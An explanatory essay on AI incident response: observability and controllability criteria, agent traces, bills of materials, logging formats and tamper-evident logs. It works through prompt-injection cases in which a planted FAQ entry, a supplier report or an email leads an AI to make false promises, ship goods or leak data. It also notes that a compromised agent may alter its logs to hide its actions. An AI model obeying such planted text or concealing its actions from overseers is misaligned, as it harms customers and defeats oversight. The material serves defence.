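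*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) treats a model's context as its state and proves that a standard language model is observable if the whole context is visible and the model picks its words by a fixed rule. If the operator has added instructions that the user can't see, several internal histories can produce the same output, and the user can't tell which one occurred, although the operator, who sees the instructions, can. So Company I may be unable to observe a system that its supplier can observe. Even when a system is observable in this formal sense, someone might reconstruct everything the model read and computed and still not know why the computation ended in a promise of free returns.

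Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) come closer to a usable test in *GenCtrl*. They treat a conversation as a control system in which the user's prompts are the inputs and a chosen property of the reply, such as its formality on a scale from 0 to 1, is the output. They count a level of formality as controllable if users can reach it from a large share of starting conversations, set at 90% in their experiments. They asked three small models, with three to four billion weights each, for stories of a given formality and told them after each attempt how far off they were. Without worked examples, none of the models covered the full range within five turns. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

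These models are small, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. The distinction between reaching an output and getting it on request matters more. The largest Qwen model tested, with 14 billion weights, covered more of the range than the smaller ones, but its stories missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for levels picked at random. For a responder, the equivalent would be knowing that some command stops the agent without knowing which. Cheng and colleagues caution that their guarantees hold only for the chosen prompts, starting points and measured property. An organisation that wanted a similar guarantee for incident response would first have to define all three, which the AI Safety Institute hasn't done.

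### Transparency, explainability and monitoring

Observability is easy to confuse with other properties people want from AI. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework that NIST is now revising, distinguishes three of these: transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability how it made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

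NIST uses "transparency" to mean the availability of information about a system, including its design choices and training data, to the people who interact with it. A developer might publish a long account of how it trained a model but keep no record of what the model does once deployed. A bank might publish nothing about its loan assistant but log every step it takes. The bank's system is more observable to its response team, though an outsider would find the developer more transparent.

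Explainability overlaps with observability because the institute's definition of observability includes the basis for a decision. But responders can often act without an explanation. If they can see from the record that the chatbot fetched the same FAQ entry before every false promise, Company I has good reason to remove that entry, even if nobody can explain how the model weighed it against the company's returns policy. Conversely, a good general explanation of how a model scores loan applications won't identify a corrupted customer record.

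Observability is a property of a system, and it limits what people can find by monitoring that system. Ordinary computer monitoring tracks processor load, memory and network traffic, all of which may look normal while an agent orders the wrong goods. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) argues that operators of agents need "decision lineage", a record of what the agent observed, what action it proposed, what the policy check decided, which tool ran and what happened as a result. A system that keeps this record perfectly can still cause harm for hours if nobody reads it. Reading the record doesn't stop the harm by itself either, and *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) points out that current observability tools for agents collect data for later inspection and don't directly influence a run in progress.

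### Alignment and off switches

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it tries to do what its developers or users intend. Alignment makes incidents less likely, and controllability limits the damage when they happen. An aligned agent can still act on a false report, and its owner then needs a way to intervene. A badly aligned model may be easy to contain if it has no tools and runs in a sealed test environment.

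The two properties are connected, though, because some controls, such as telling an agent in its chat window to stop, work only if the AI system cooperates. ISO/IEC defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system can't listen for or carry out feasible instructions, and its list of causes includes "system defection" as well as lost communications. The AI Safety Institute recommends a separate control interface that has higher privileges and stays unaffected when the AI system behaves abnormally. With such an interface, the operator can cut off the agent's access to the warehouse whether or not the agent obeys the request to stop.

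An off switch is usually the least precise of the many controls available. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends reducing a suspect agent's autonomy by pausing the tools that act on the outside world, letting it only simulate its actions, or requiring a person to approve them. Operators can also revoke its short-lived credentials while keeping the session for investigators. Having this range of controls counts in a system's favour under the institute's criterion, which includes localised control and covers recovery as well as containment. In the institute's shipping scenario, switching off the planning agent would prevent further orders but would not recover the unauthorised goods that had already left the warehouse.

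## Whether AI systems need criteria of their own

A payroll server can also be more or less observable and controllable, so the AI Safety Institute needs a reason to make these properties criteria for AI in particular. The AI Safety Institute gives its reason in a "gap analysis" that compares AI systems with conventional ones. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can prevent every AI incident.
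2. Existing methods of detection and containment work because conventional systems have a relatively fixed composition.
3. AI systems change their internal state and their dependencies with each use.
4. Organisations should therefore add finer observation and finer control on top of the existing response cycle.

### Incidents that nobody can prevent

The first premise is true of all computer systems, not only AI. In a footnote, the institute accepts that increasingly sophisticated attacks make complete prevention impossible in ordinary systems too. It also cites a 2024 survey in which few small and medium-sized companies had set up emergency response procedures. A company without these procedures needs them whether it runs a chatbot or a payroll server. So the premise supports spending more on response, but it doesn't show that AI systems need new criteria.

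The institute could reply that prevention fails more often with AI. A firewall can block all traffic of a given type, but nobody can list every sentence that might mislead a model. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a determined attacker can rephrase a malicious prompt to get past a filter that looks for known ones. That is a good reason to expect more incidents, but whether existing methods can handle them depends on the other premises.

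### How fixed conventional systems are

The institute argues that AI systems make it harder to define logs and anomalies in advance and to isolate one known unit at a time, because both practices depend on the system's components staying fixed. For example, someone might accidentally include personal information in the data that a RAG system retrieves from. If the operator can't find and isolate the file containing it, it may have to shut down the whole system.

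But much conventional software also changes as it runs. A large online shop may consist of hundreds of small programs, and its cloud platform starts and removes copies of them as traffic rises and falls, so the copy that handled a purchase at noon may be gone an hour later. Engineers handle this with distributed tracing, in which each request carries an identifier that every program records. They can also withdraw one faulty program while the rest of the shop stays open. The institute's own plans include distributed tracing, partial halting and safe rollback, and Meghnagi and colleagues recommend OpenTelemetry, a general-purpose tracing framework, for following AI agents. The gap between AI systems and a well-run cloud service is therefore smaller than the institute suggests.

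The best reply is that engineers wrote the shop's programs and know which ones can call which others, whereas an agent chooses its next tool after reading text that an attacker may have partly written. A trace could show that the production-planning agent read an outside report and then ordered a shipment, but not which sentence led to the order. Isolation can also fail, because removing the report leaves behind any copy of the planted instruction that the agent saved to its memory. The reply is convincing for agents and for many RAG systems, but it has little force for a model that checks photographs of I-beams and engine parts for cracks, because that model follows the same steps every time.

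### What changes while a system runs

The institute states the third premise strongly, writing that AI "autonomously updates and evolves during operation". If this refers to the weights, it is wrong for most deployed models, whose weights stay fixed between releases. This helps investigators, because whoever runs the model can keep the exact file and check that nobody has altered it. If the weights changed with every conversation, the version that failed might be gone before anyone could examine it.

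Almost everything around the weights can change, though. Suppose an insurer's assistant correctly tells one customer on Monday that a policy excludes flooding, then tells another on Tuesday that the policy covers it. Somebody may have edited the policy document, or the assistant may have stored a false note in its memory. The second customer may have worded the question differently. The model chooses words partly at random, so the answer may have changed by chance. The provider may also have replaced the model overnight.

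Investigators can compare the two days if the insurer keeps the right records. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, lists these in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025): the prompt, the answer, the model's version, the documents fetched, the tools called and an identifier that links them. The group also wants organisations to keep the raw output, because the same input may not produce it again.

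It would be more accurate to say that an AI system's text, data and connections change often while its weights usually don't. That is still a reason to observe the system closely, and the job looks more manageable because ordinary software can record most of those changes. Updates by an outside provider are harder to record, because a customer may not know about one unless the provider announces it. Some developers also train later models on customers' inputs, and the Coalition asks these developers to track which inputs they have used.

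The institute's premise is reasonable for agents because it concerns AI systems, which include memory, documents and outside services as well as a model. However, the institute's references to updating "through learning" still give the wrong impression.

### Adding to the old cycle

The institute describes its proposal as an overlay on the existing response cycle. The overlay includes finer observation and control, and a mechanism through which AI learns from past incidents to improve them.

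NIST's draft guidance supports more detailed monitoring of AI systems more clearly than it supports finer control over them. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) apply the Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. For securing AI systems, they call for new monitoring of the actions an AI takes, including any code it writes and runs, and suggest that investigators may need new tools and expertise. They also consider containment more important when incidents move faster than people can, but write that "the methods of containing these incidents remain the same".

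The institute says its approach aligns with the Cyber AI Profile, and cites two measures: analysing model logs and suspending the autonomy of a compromised AI system. Megas and colleagues include both in the draft profile, but under AI used for defence. The alignment on containment is therefore weaker than the institute implies.

NIST may yet change its position. The phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" appears in the containment entry and throughout the draft. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), which draws on more than 1,400 comments on the draft, reports complaints that the phrase is ambiguous and can hide what is different about AI. One suggestion was to agree minimum standards for matters such as telemetry (the data a system reports about its own operation), agents' privileges and recovery tests. NIST preferred to write that it had identified "no AI-specific cybersecurity program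 considerations". This wording leaves room for NIST to have missed something, but under the definition NIST proposed for it, existing activities would still count as sufficient.

Megas and colleagues are right that many containment methods carry over to AI systems. Revoking an agent's password works much like revoking a person's, and database administrators can already delete a bad record. Finding the record that caused the model's error is harder. Much of what the institute presents as a containment problem is therefore a problem of observation, though instructions that have spread into an agent's memory are difficult to contain even after someone has found the source.

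The self-improving mechanism is the least secure part of the proposal. The institute argues that manual improvement can't keep up with systems that change so often. But the Coalition warns that attackers can target AI tools used for investigation, and Meghnagi and colleagues note that a model's safety rules may make it refuse to examine malicious text. An organisation that relies on such a mechanism would need to observe and control it as well. The institute's best argument for the mechanism is its speed, since in the institute's shipping scenario the goods had left before anyone noticed. But a simple rule that holds unusual night-time orders for approval might also have stopped the shipment.

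### Phases without a criterion

Neither observability nor controllability directly covers preparation, communication, care for people harmed, or learning. If Company I found the planted FAQ entry in one minute and isolated it in two, it would do well on both criteria even if it never told customers whether they could still return goods for free.

The institute can answer that an overlay leaves the rest of the cycle in place, so Company I would still have its press officers and review meeting. It also covers some of the missing subjects elsewhere in the approach book. It wants senior executives to lead the work and fund it continuously, and it proposes shared response protocols, an early-warning network between organisations, and a process for feeding the results of each incident back into the system's records.

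It also argues that observability helps settle who should bear a loss. The United Nations model law on automated contracts, as the institute summarises it, attributes an automated action to the party using the system unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. But if the user could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it, the other party can't rely on it. For example, a customer might suspect a mistake if a television is offered for one dollar, but has little reason to suspect one when told that returns are free. The institute contends that nobody can judge what was foreseeable without a record of what led to the decision.

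These answers help, but the neglected phases need changes for AI too. The Coalition's preparations include deciding who may put new model weights into service and adding machine learning engineers to the response team. Microsoft writes on its security blog that privacy settings which limit logging also limit the evidence of what a user saw, a conflict that organisations should resolve before an incident. Notifying customers, the usual step after a data leak, does little for someone who has already taken a wrong drug dose on a chatbot's advice. An evaluator should treat observability and controllability as two criteria among several.

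### Does the old playbook break?

Microsoft's post says that most fundamentals of crisis response still hold for AI, although AI disrupts the usual routine of tracing a fault, patching it and repeating the input to prove that the patch works. Someone must still be in command, the team should stop the harm without waiting for a full investigation, staff should feel safe raising an alarm early, and messages should distinguish what the team knows from what it only suspects.

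Microsoft would add categories of harm, such as dangerous instructions, and signals, such as a sudden rise in user complaints. It also recommends longer monitoring after a fix and support for responders who have to read disturbing material. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* divides the repair into containment in the first hour, broader measures within 24 hours, and lasting fixes over days or weeks.

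Meghnagi and colleagues at Deloitte Italy, writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, argue that traditional frameworks rest on assumptions that fail for AI systems. These frameworks assume that systems behave deterministically, that teams can patch weaknesses, and that evidence is in familiar places such as system logs and disk images. When an attacker gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's data, the exchange may look like any other successful request on the network.

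One assumption that fails for AI systems is that a single test can verify a fix. Suppose a malicious prompt works one time in twenty. If the team's fix does nothing, a single test still has a 95% chance of passing. The team would need 59 independent passes in a row to bring the chance of being misled below 5%. In the payroll case, one rejected login with the old password would have been fairly convincing evidence that the fix worked.

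The two positions overlap, and both can be right. Meghnagi and colleagues also say organisations needn't rebuild their response programmes from scratch. They propose extending them over 90 days, starting with inventories and logging and ending with exercises and regression tests, which check that a fix hasn't damaged something else. Microsoft's enduring principles mostly concern how people work together, which depends little on whether the software is predictable, whereas the assumptions that Meghnagi and colleagues criticise mostly concern evidence and repair.

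Meghnagi and colleagues differ from Microsoft mostly on which events to handle. They define an AI security incident as a compromise of confidentiality, integrity or availability through an AI-specific attack. This excludes cases where a chatbot's flattery leads a user into delusion, which Microsoft's broader categories of harm could include. Their definition would therefore change the scope of a security team's work less than Microsoft's categories would.

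### What other frameworks add

NIST planned a fuller public draft of its Cyber AI Profile for 2026. In late 2026, NIST was still reviewing comments on the project, by then called the *Cyber SI Profile*, and listed no newer draft.

The companion control overlays are further behind. Each will adapt SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, to a particular use of AI. NIST had aimed to publish the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* covers five planned use cases, including single agents and groups of agents, but the newest draft material it lists is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI. NIST has yet to list a draft overlay for agents, the use for which the institute's argument is strongest.

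CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) describes how companies voluntarily report incidents and weaknesses to the US agency, which triages and analyses the reports, adds context and shares information more widely where needed. CISA drew on two tabletop exercises to develop the playbook, in which industry, government and international partners talked through hypothetical AI incidents.

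In an August 2026 survey of critical infrastructure, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, make incident response one of five criteria for judging whether AI is fit for use in places such as power grids. The others are the time from detection to containment, explainability and interpretability, resistance to attack, and the reduction of supply-chain risk. This survey is also titled *SoK* but is separate from the survey of attacks on agents.

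| Framework and status in late 2026 | Preparation | Detection and analysis | Containment, eradication and recovery | Communication and learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute: approach book published | Executive leadership, steady funding, records of components | Observability | Controllability | Feedback from incidents, early-warning network |
| Megas and colleagues: preliminary draft | Regular tests of backups and earlier models | Monitoring of AI actions, records of data and model versions | Usual containment methods; retraining in the hardest recoveries | Coordination with outside AI providers |
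| NIST control overlays: outline for predictive AI | Adapted controls planned for five uses | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Coalition for Secure AI: version 1.0 published | Model inventory, prompt versions, quarterly exercises | Logs of prompts, documents and tool calls | Separate measures for each type of system | Review within one to two weeks, sharing of attack methods |
| CISA: playbook published | Information sharing built into response plans | Triage and analysis of shared reports | Not its main subject | Wider sharing of findings |
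| CSIRO's *SoK*: research paper | Trained staff, AI-specific response plans | Explanations that operators can use | Fast containment, safe fallback procedures | Response capacity defined only as far as recovery |

The Coalition comes closest to the institute's idea of localised control. It recommends resetting an assistant's memory, quarantining a RAG system's data source, and disabling an agent's tools. It includes these steps in the existing incident response cycle and does not make controllability a separate criterion, so organisations can adopt the institute's measures without its criteria.

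A criterion is still useful for judging whether the measures are good enough if it has a threshold. For example, an evaluator could test the criterion in Microsoft's guidance that the team can carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, before it knows the cause. CSIRO's measure of the time from detection to containment is also testable, though the acceptable time depends on the system. The researchers cite infrastructure that needs responses in under 500 milliseconds, for which a 60-minute limit would be far too long.

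The frameworks also disagree about what to do first. The Coalition tells responders to make forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft puts stopping the harm first. Recording an agent's context and tool calls as it runs reduces this conflict, because responders then have less to copy before they stop it.

In CSIRO's example of a power grid, an attacker corrupts a source that the grid's AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action, and an operator under time pressure carries it out. Isolating the source and pausing the assistant would not undo the switching action, and other tools may already have reused the false information. The responders have to stabilise the grid as well as the AI system, possibly with an operator who still believes the assistant's advice.

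## Reconstructing what an AI system did

In the power grid example, responders can isolate the corrupted source only if they know that the assistant consulted it. They would normally learn this from a trace, a time-ordered record that links a request to every model call, retrieval, tool use and memory change it caused. A trace covers what the system received, fetched, did and returned, which is the outward half of observability. Responders may also need to read the model's reasoning text or activations to work out why it responded as it did, but a good trace shows them which step to examine.

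In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a review of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a trace from provenance, which records how the items in the trace relate to one another. They also separate what influenced an output from what supports it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Responders mostly look for influences, because they need to find what to remove, while an auditor checking whether a loan decision was justified looks for support.

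### What a trace must hold

Suppose an insurer's RAG assistant wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers flooding. Investigators need her question and the query the software sent to the search system, since the software may have reworded the question. They need to know which databases and search services the system tried and any filters it applied. They also need the documents returned, the full prompt the software assembled from them, the model's version and settings, and the answer.

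With these records, investigators can check one stage at a time. If the search never returned the customer's policy, the search failed. If it returned last year's policy, somebody failed to update the document store. The software may have found the right policy but cut the relevant page to save space. If the flooding exclusion was in the prompt and the answer contradicts it, the model made the error. The AI Safety Institute warns that a company that observes only inputs and outputs can't tell contaminated data from a faulty outside service or a hallucination.

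An agent needs a record like this for every model call, and its trace should also include:

- its plans and any changes to them
- each tool call, with its arguments (the details passed to the tool) and its result
- what it read from memory and wrote to it
- any work it handed to another agent
- the identity and permissions under which it acted

The invented trace below adds details to the institute's shipping scenario, in which a planning agent reads a report containing a planted command and ships goods that nobody ordered. Every entry in the trace would carry the same request identifier.

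| Time | Entry | What responders would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:03 | A scheduler starts the planning agent, version 3.2, under an account that may ship up to 500 units | Who or what started the run, and whether the agent stayed within its permissions |
| 02:10:05 | Model call, with the model's exact version. Plan: read new supplier reports, update the week's schedule | That the original plan included no shipment |
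| 02:10:11 | Search for new supplier reports; returns report 88 and a hash of its text | Where the command came from, and whether anyone has changed the report since |
| 02:10:19 | Memory write: "Clear warehouse B before 03:00", source report 88 | A copy of the command that survives the report's removal |
| 02:10:24 | Model call. Plan now includes shipping warehouse B's stock | When the agent departed from its task |
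| 02:10:26 | Planning agent delegates the shipment to a shipping agent | Why an agent that never read the report placed the order |
| 02:10:29 | Policy check, version 6: approved, because the order is under 500 units | Whether the check failed or worked as written |
| 02:10:31 | Tool call: ship 400 units from warehouse B to a named address. Result: accepted | Which goods left and where they went |

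The memory entry is probably the easiest to overlook. Without it, responders might delete report 88, restart the agent and find another truck being loaded the next night. The last entry would be nearly useless if it gave only the tool's name, because a planning agent may order many legitimate shipments in a day.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) provides a sample log entry for a single tool call. The entry links the session, the plan, the call and the capability token, the credential that permitted the call. Investigators could then search for every call that used a particular token after a particular change of plan. The entry also records which version of the policy authorised the call. In the shipping trace, that field would show that the agent didn't bypass the check, so the company should reconsider its limit of 500 units.

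Even a complete trace shows only the order of events, not their causes. It may show that an agent changed its plan after reading a particular report, but something else in the agent's context might have caused the change. To test this, investigators can rerun the step with and without the report, several times each because the model's output varies. They can do this only if they have kept the whole context and still have access to the same model version.

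### Matching records to causes

Accident investigators in fields such as aviation trace a crash through a chain of causes, from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this approach and divides the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools). In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to its system prompt.

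Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. A request may be ambiguous, a tool may be unavailable, or a web page may contain a planted instruction.

Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. It might overlook existing code, fail to understand that subscriptions need recurring billing, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. These labels describe visible behaviour and don't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

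One incident can involve system, contextual and cognitive factors. In the shipping case, the scaffolding failed to filter the report (system), an attacker had planted a command in it (contextual), and the agent treated the command as part of its job (cognitive). The distinction is useful because different people can fix each part. The provider can improve the filter, and the company using the agent can stop it from reading unvetted reports.

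To find out which factors apply, Ezell and colleagues call for three kinds of information: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. This condensed version of their mapping shows which factors each record can help identify.

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activity logs** | | | |
| System prompt; scaffolding logs | Yes | No | No |
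| User prompts; outside material | No | Yes | No |
| Reasoning text; responses and actions; times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **System documentation and access** | | | |
| Documentation, change logs, system artifacts such as code | Yes | No | No |
| Exact settings; access to the model (mainly for reruns) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Tool information** | | | |
| Version, permitted actions, access requirements, state, errors | No | Yes | No |

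The mapping is too strict in places. It links user prompts only to contextual factors, but investigators must read a request to show that an agent misunderstood it. The mapping works better as a guide to where to look first.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without any action by the user. Public information was enough to suggest a factor of each kind, but not to establish whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues would want the email, intermediate prompts, outputs and reasoning text, plus change logs to judge whether the patch was adequate.

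EchoLeak was an attack, and reports of attacks on agents need more detail than the 2025 framework requires. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list 17 elements that such a report should describe. The list adds memory reads and writes, which can reveal tampering, and the full chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started the task. It also adds the trust boundaries between components, the messages between agents, and the protocols that coordinate the agents.

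For autonomy, tools and the arrangement of agents, the list includes both what the design allows and what happened in the incident. This distinction is useful because a company might document that a person approves every shipment, even though the night shift has switched approvals off.

Pustozerova and colleagues' list includes the authentication tokens that an agent used, but anyone who stole a log containing working credentials could use them, so it would be safer to record an identifier for each token. They also warn about entries that are accurate but too low-level to interpret. For example, a log may show that an agent clicked on a certain region of a web page, when responders need to know that it pressed "approve". Which elements should be mandatory remains an open question, partly because responders may not have time to fill in a long form.

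### Three companies and one poisoned entry

In the institute's call centre scenario, three companies hold different parts of the evidence about a chatbot's false promises of free returns. Company G developed the language model, Company H fine-tuned it (trained it further) for call centres, and Company I uses it to answer customers. The promises begin at 2 p.m. Companies G and H find nothing wrong with their parts, and investigators find no trace of anyone overriding the chatbot's commands.

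These findings can all be true. The attacker changed an FAQ entry, so he didn't need to touch the model, the training data or the chatbot's settings. Company H's logs cover training that presumably ended before the attack, and Company G's tests would not include Company I's altered entry.

The chatbot's retrieval log and the edit history of the FAQ database are the records most likely to reveal the cause. If Company I runs the system itself, it should hold both. An investigator could compare 40 conversations in which the chatbot promised free returns with 40 in which it didn't. If entry 212 appears in all of the first group and none of the second, it is the most likely cause. She then opens the version of the entry that the chatbot retrieved and finds the planted instruction. Finally, she repeats some of the customers' questions several times each with the previous version in place. If the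 promises stop, she has found the cause without seeing Company G's weights or Company H's training data.

The edit history shows which account changed the entry and when, and from there the case becomes an ordinary security investigation. The instruction has no effect until a customer's question brings up that entry, so the edit may be days older than the first false promise. An investigator who searched only the logs from 2 p.m. would miss the edit.

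The automatic monitoring in the institute's improved version of the story would be faster, but someone could make the diagnosis just by comparing two ordinary logs.

The comparison gets harder if Company H hosts the chatbot, because Company H would then hold the retrieval log and Company I the edit history, and neither could compare them alone. Both logs would need to use the same entry numbers and versions, and the contract would need to let each company obtain the other's records during an incident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests a general division of labour for agents, in which developers build the logging, deployers configure and protect it, and whoever operates the orchestration layer, which coordinates several agents, keeps the records coherent across organisations.

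Better logging by the user doesn't always help. In another of the institute's scenarios, Company F's AI gives incorrect instructions that damage the company's relationship with a business partner. Company D, which made the base model, finds no fault in it. Company E fine-tuned the model on data from several sources, some of it mislabelled, but lacks the training logs that would show where the bad labels came in. Company F couldn't trace them even if it recorded every conversation in full. A victim of someone else's agent may have to start with the logs from its own machines, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

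### What a bill of materials adds

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a piece of software's components. When somebody finds a flaw in a widely used component, a company with such lists can quickly identify which of its products contain that component. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed an equivalent for AI. The institute relies on this document and summarises it as requiring a list that covers both static and dynamic aspects of a system.

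The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed in May 2026 with voluntary minimum elements for a list describing an AI system, grouped into seven clusters. One cluster describes the list, including its author, date and digital signature. The others cover the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators. For each model, the list should give the version, the producer, the training methods and a hash of the model file. For each dataset, it should give the origin, the sensitivity and a hash.

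A list like this would help Company I rule out causes. If the hash of the model file in use matches the listed one, nobody has swapped the file. The list could also show that the chatbot reads from the FAQ database, because the elements include databases and the flow of data between components. But it would describe that database the same way before and after the attack. A hash of the FAQ data would change, but it would also change whenever an employee corrected a phone number. The list wouldn't include the afternoon's conversations, the entries the chatbot fetched or the promises it made.

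The institute acknowledges that an SBOM for AI "does not directly cover" the analysis of behaviour or the detection of risks at run time. It wants to combine the SBOM with observations of the running system. For example, each trace could cite the SBOM version in use at the time instead of listing every component.

The G7 group considered adding an AI system's level of autonomy as a separate element, which could help in assessing how much damage a compromise might do. It decided against this and noted that jurisdictions may address autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. The omission matters for agents because two planning agents could have identical models, libraries and datasets, while one drafts orders for a manager and the other sends them straight to the warehouse.

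### A common format

When several companies contribute to a trace, it helps if their software uses the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, a general-purpose tracing framework, divides a trace into spans, each of which records one operation, such as a model call or a search. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, and settings such as the random seed. It has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that responded, so investigators can see which dated version responded to a request for a general name such as "gpt-4". The conventions still have "Development" status, so the fields may change.

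OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes most of the content that investigators want optional. Prompts, outputs, system instructions, search queries, retrieved documents and the arguments of tool calls are "opt-in", meaning that software leaves them out unless somebody turns them on. A company could follow the conventions correctly and know that a shipping tool ran at 02:10:31, but not how many units it shipped or where.

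Turning on the record of retrieved documents would not fully solve Company I's problem. The record should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document, but the format doesn't require a version or a hash. The log would point to entry 212, but if the attacker had since restored the original wording, an investigator who opened that entry would find nothing wrong. Company I would have to log each document's version number and keep the old versions. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording the version of outside data, or the full data if there is no versioning or the agent can change them.

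The conventions predefine operations for retrieving documents, running tools and invoking agents, but they also lack one for writing to memory. A company can add a custom operation, but two companies may then record the same event in different ways.

### Protecting the trace

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may manipulate logs to conceal what it has done. A sensible first precaution is to have separate software record the agent's calls, using an account the agent can't access.

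A second precaution makes any alteration visible. The logging software gives each entry a hash computed from the entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry and H is a cryptographic hash function. If somebody changes the delivery address in the eighth entry of the shipping trace, h₈ no longer matches the entry. An intruder who controls the log could recompute h₈ and every later hash, so the company should regularly send the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach.

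*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring agents' audit trails on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, to make the outside copy hard to rewrite. A trusted outside firm could probably serve the same purpose for many companies. Either way, entries written since the last outside copy are unprotected, so a company that sends a copy every hour could lose up to an hour of reliable evidence.

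A chain of hashes can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. If the planning agent can reach the warehouse through a connection that the logger doesn't watch, the shipment will be missing from the log even though the chain is intact. Even this limited protection seems rare. Wang and colleagues found that the works they reviewed rarely reported tamper-evident traces, although they chose those works by following citations and don't claim to cover the whole field.

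### Storage, retention and privacy

Full traces of agents can be large because the software typically resends the whole context to the model at every step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens (word fragments) to the context. A log that stores the full context each time holds 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 50), or 2.55 million tokens, which is roughly 10 megabytes at about four bytes per token. Storing only what each step added takes 100,000 tokens, or 0.4 megabytes. For 10,000 such runs a day kept for six months, the totals are about 19 terabytes and 0.7 terabytes. The smaller log is sufficient only if investigators can rebuild the exact context from it, so it must also record any text that the software shortened or removed.

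Companies can also save space by keeping only a sample of traces. A sample suits engineers who want to know how fast a service usually runs, but a company that keeps one trace in a hundred has a 99% chance of losing the trace of any particular shipment. A reasonable compromise would be to keep every trace for agents that can spend money or move goods, and sample the rest.

Companies also have to decide how long to keep what they store. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend that developers similarly keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation requires more time. They also suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

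The EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, and that six months may be too short if an attacker plants false memories gradually. One remedy would be to keep the record of each memory write for as long as the memory exists.

Keeping records longer makes the conflict with privacy worse. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal data. An older version of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required tools that capture prompts to let operators turn the capture off, and listed privacy first among its reasons. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered agreements to approved customers under which the developer stores no data by default. If such a customer keeps no log of its own, nobody may be able to reconstruct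 an incident.

The conflict is more serious for some systems than for others. Company I could solve its case largely from FAQ entry numbers and versions, which contain no personal data, and would need only a few customers' questions for the reruns. In a case like EchoLeak, the evidence includes an email in somebody's inbox and the private data that the assistant revealed, so removing personal information from the log could remove the evidence too. A company can reduce the problem by keeping identifiers, times, versions and hashes for a long time, and keeping the full text for a shorter time with tighter access controls.

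A company may also disclose less than it records. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping fuller ones for investigators who ask. Pustozerova and colleagues give a security reason for limiting disclosure, which is that an attacker might cause an incident at a company with a duty to report just to get its confidential information into the report.

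## Finding out why it did it

Responders with a good trace know which step went wrong. To learn why the model took that step, they can rerun the model under different conditions, read its written reasoning, or examine its activations. The AI Safety Institute warns that AI's "black-box nature and low reproducibility" make root causes hard to find. Each method addresses part of this difficulty, but all three can miss a fault in the infrastructure that runs the model.

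### What counts as a root cause

For practical purposes, a root cause is a factor whose removal would have prevented the event. Because a model's output is partly random, "prevented" often has to mean "made much less likely".

Several factors can meet this test at once. Either filtering out the planted command or lowering the approval limit would have stopped the unauthorised shipment. Closing the warehouse would have stopped it too, so investigators also have to ask which factors somebody could reasonably have changed.

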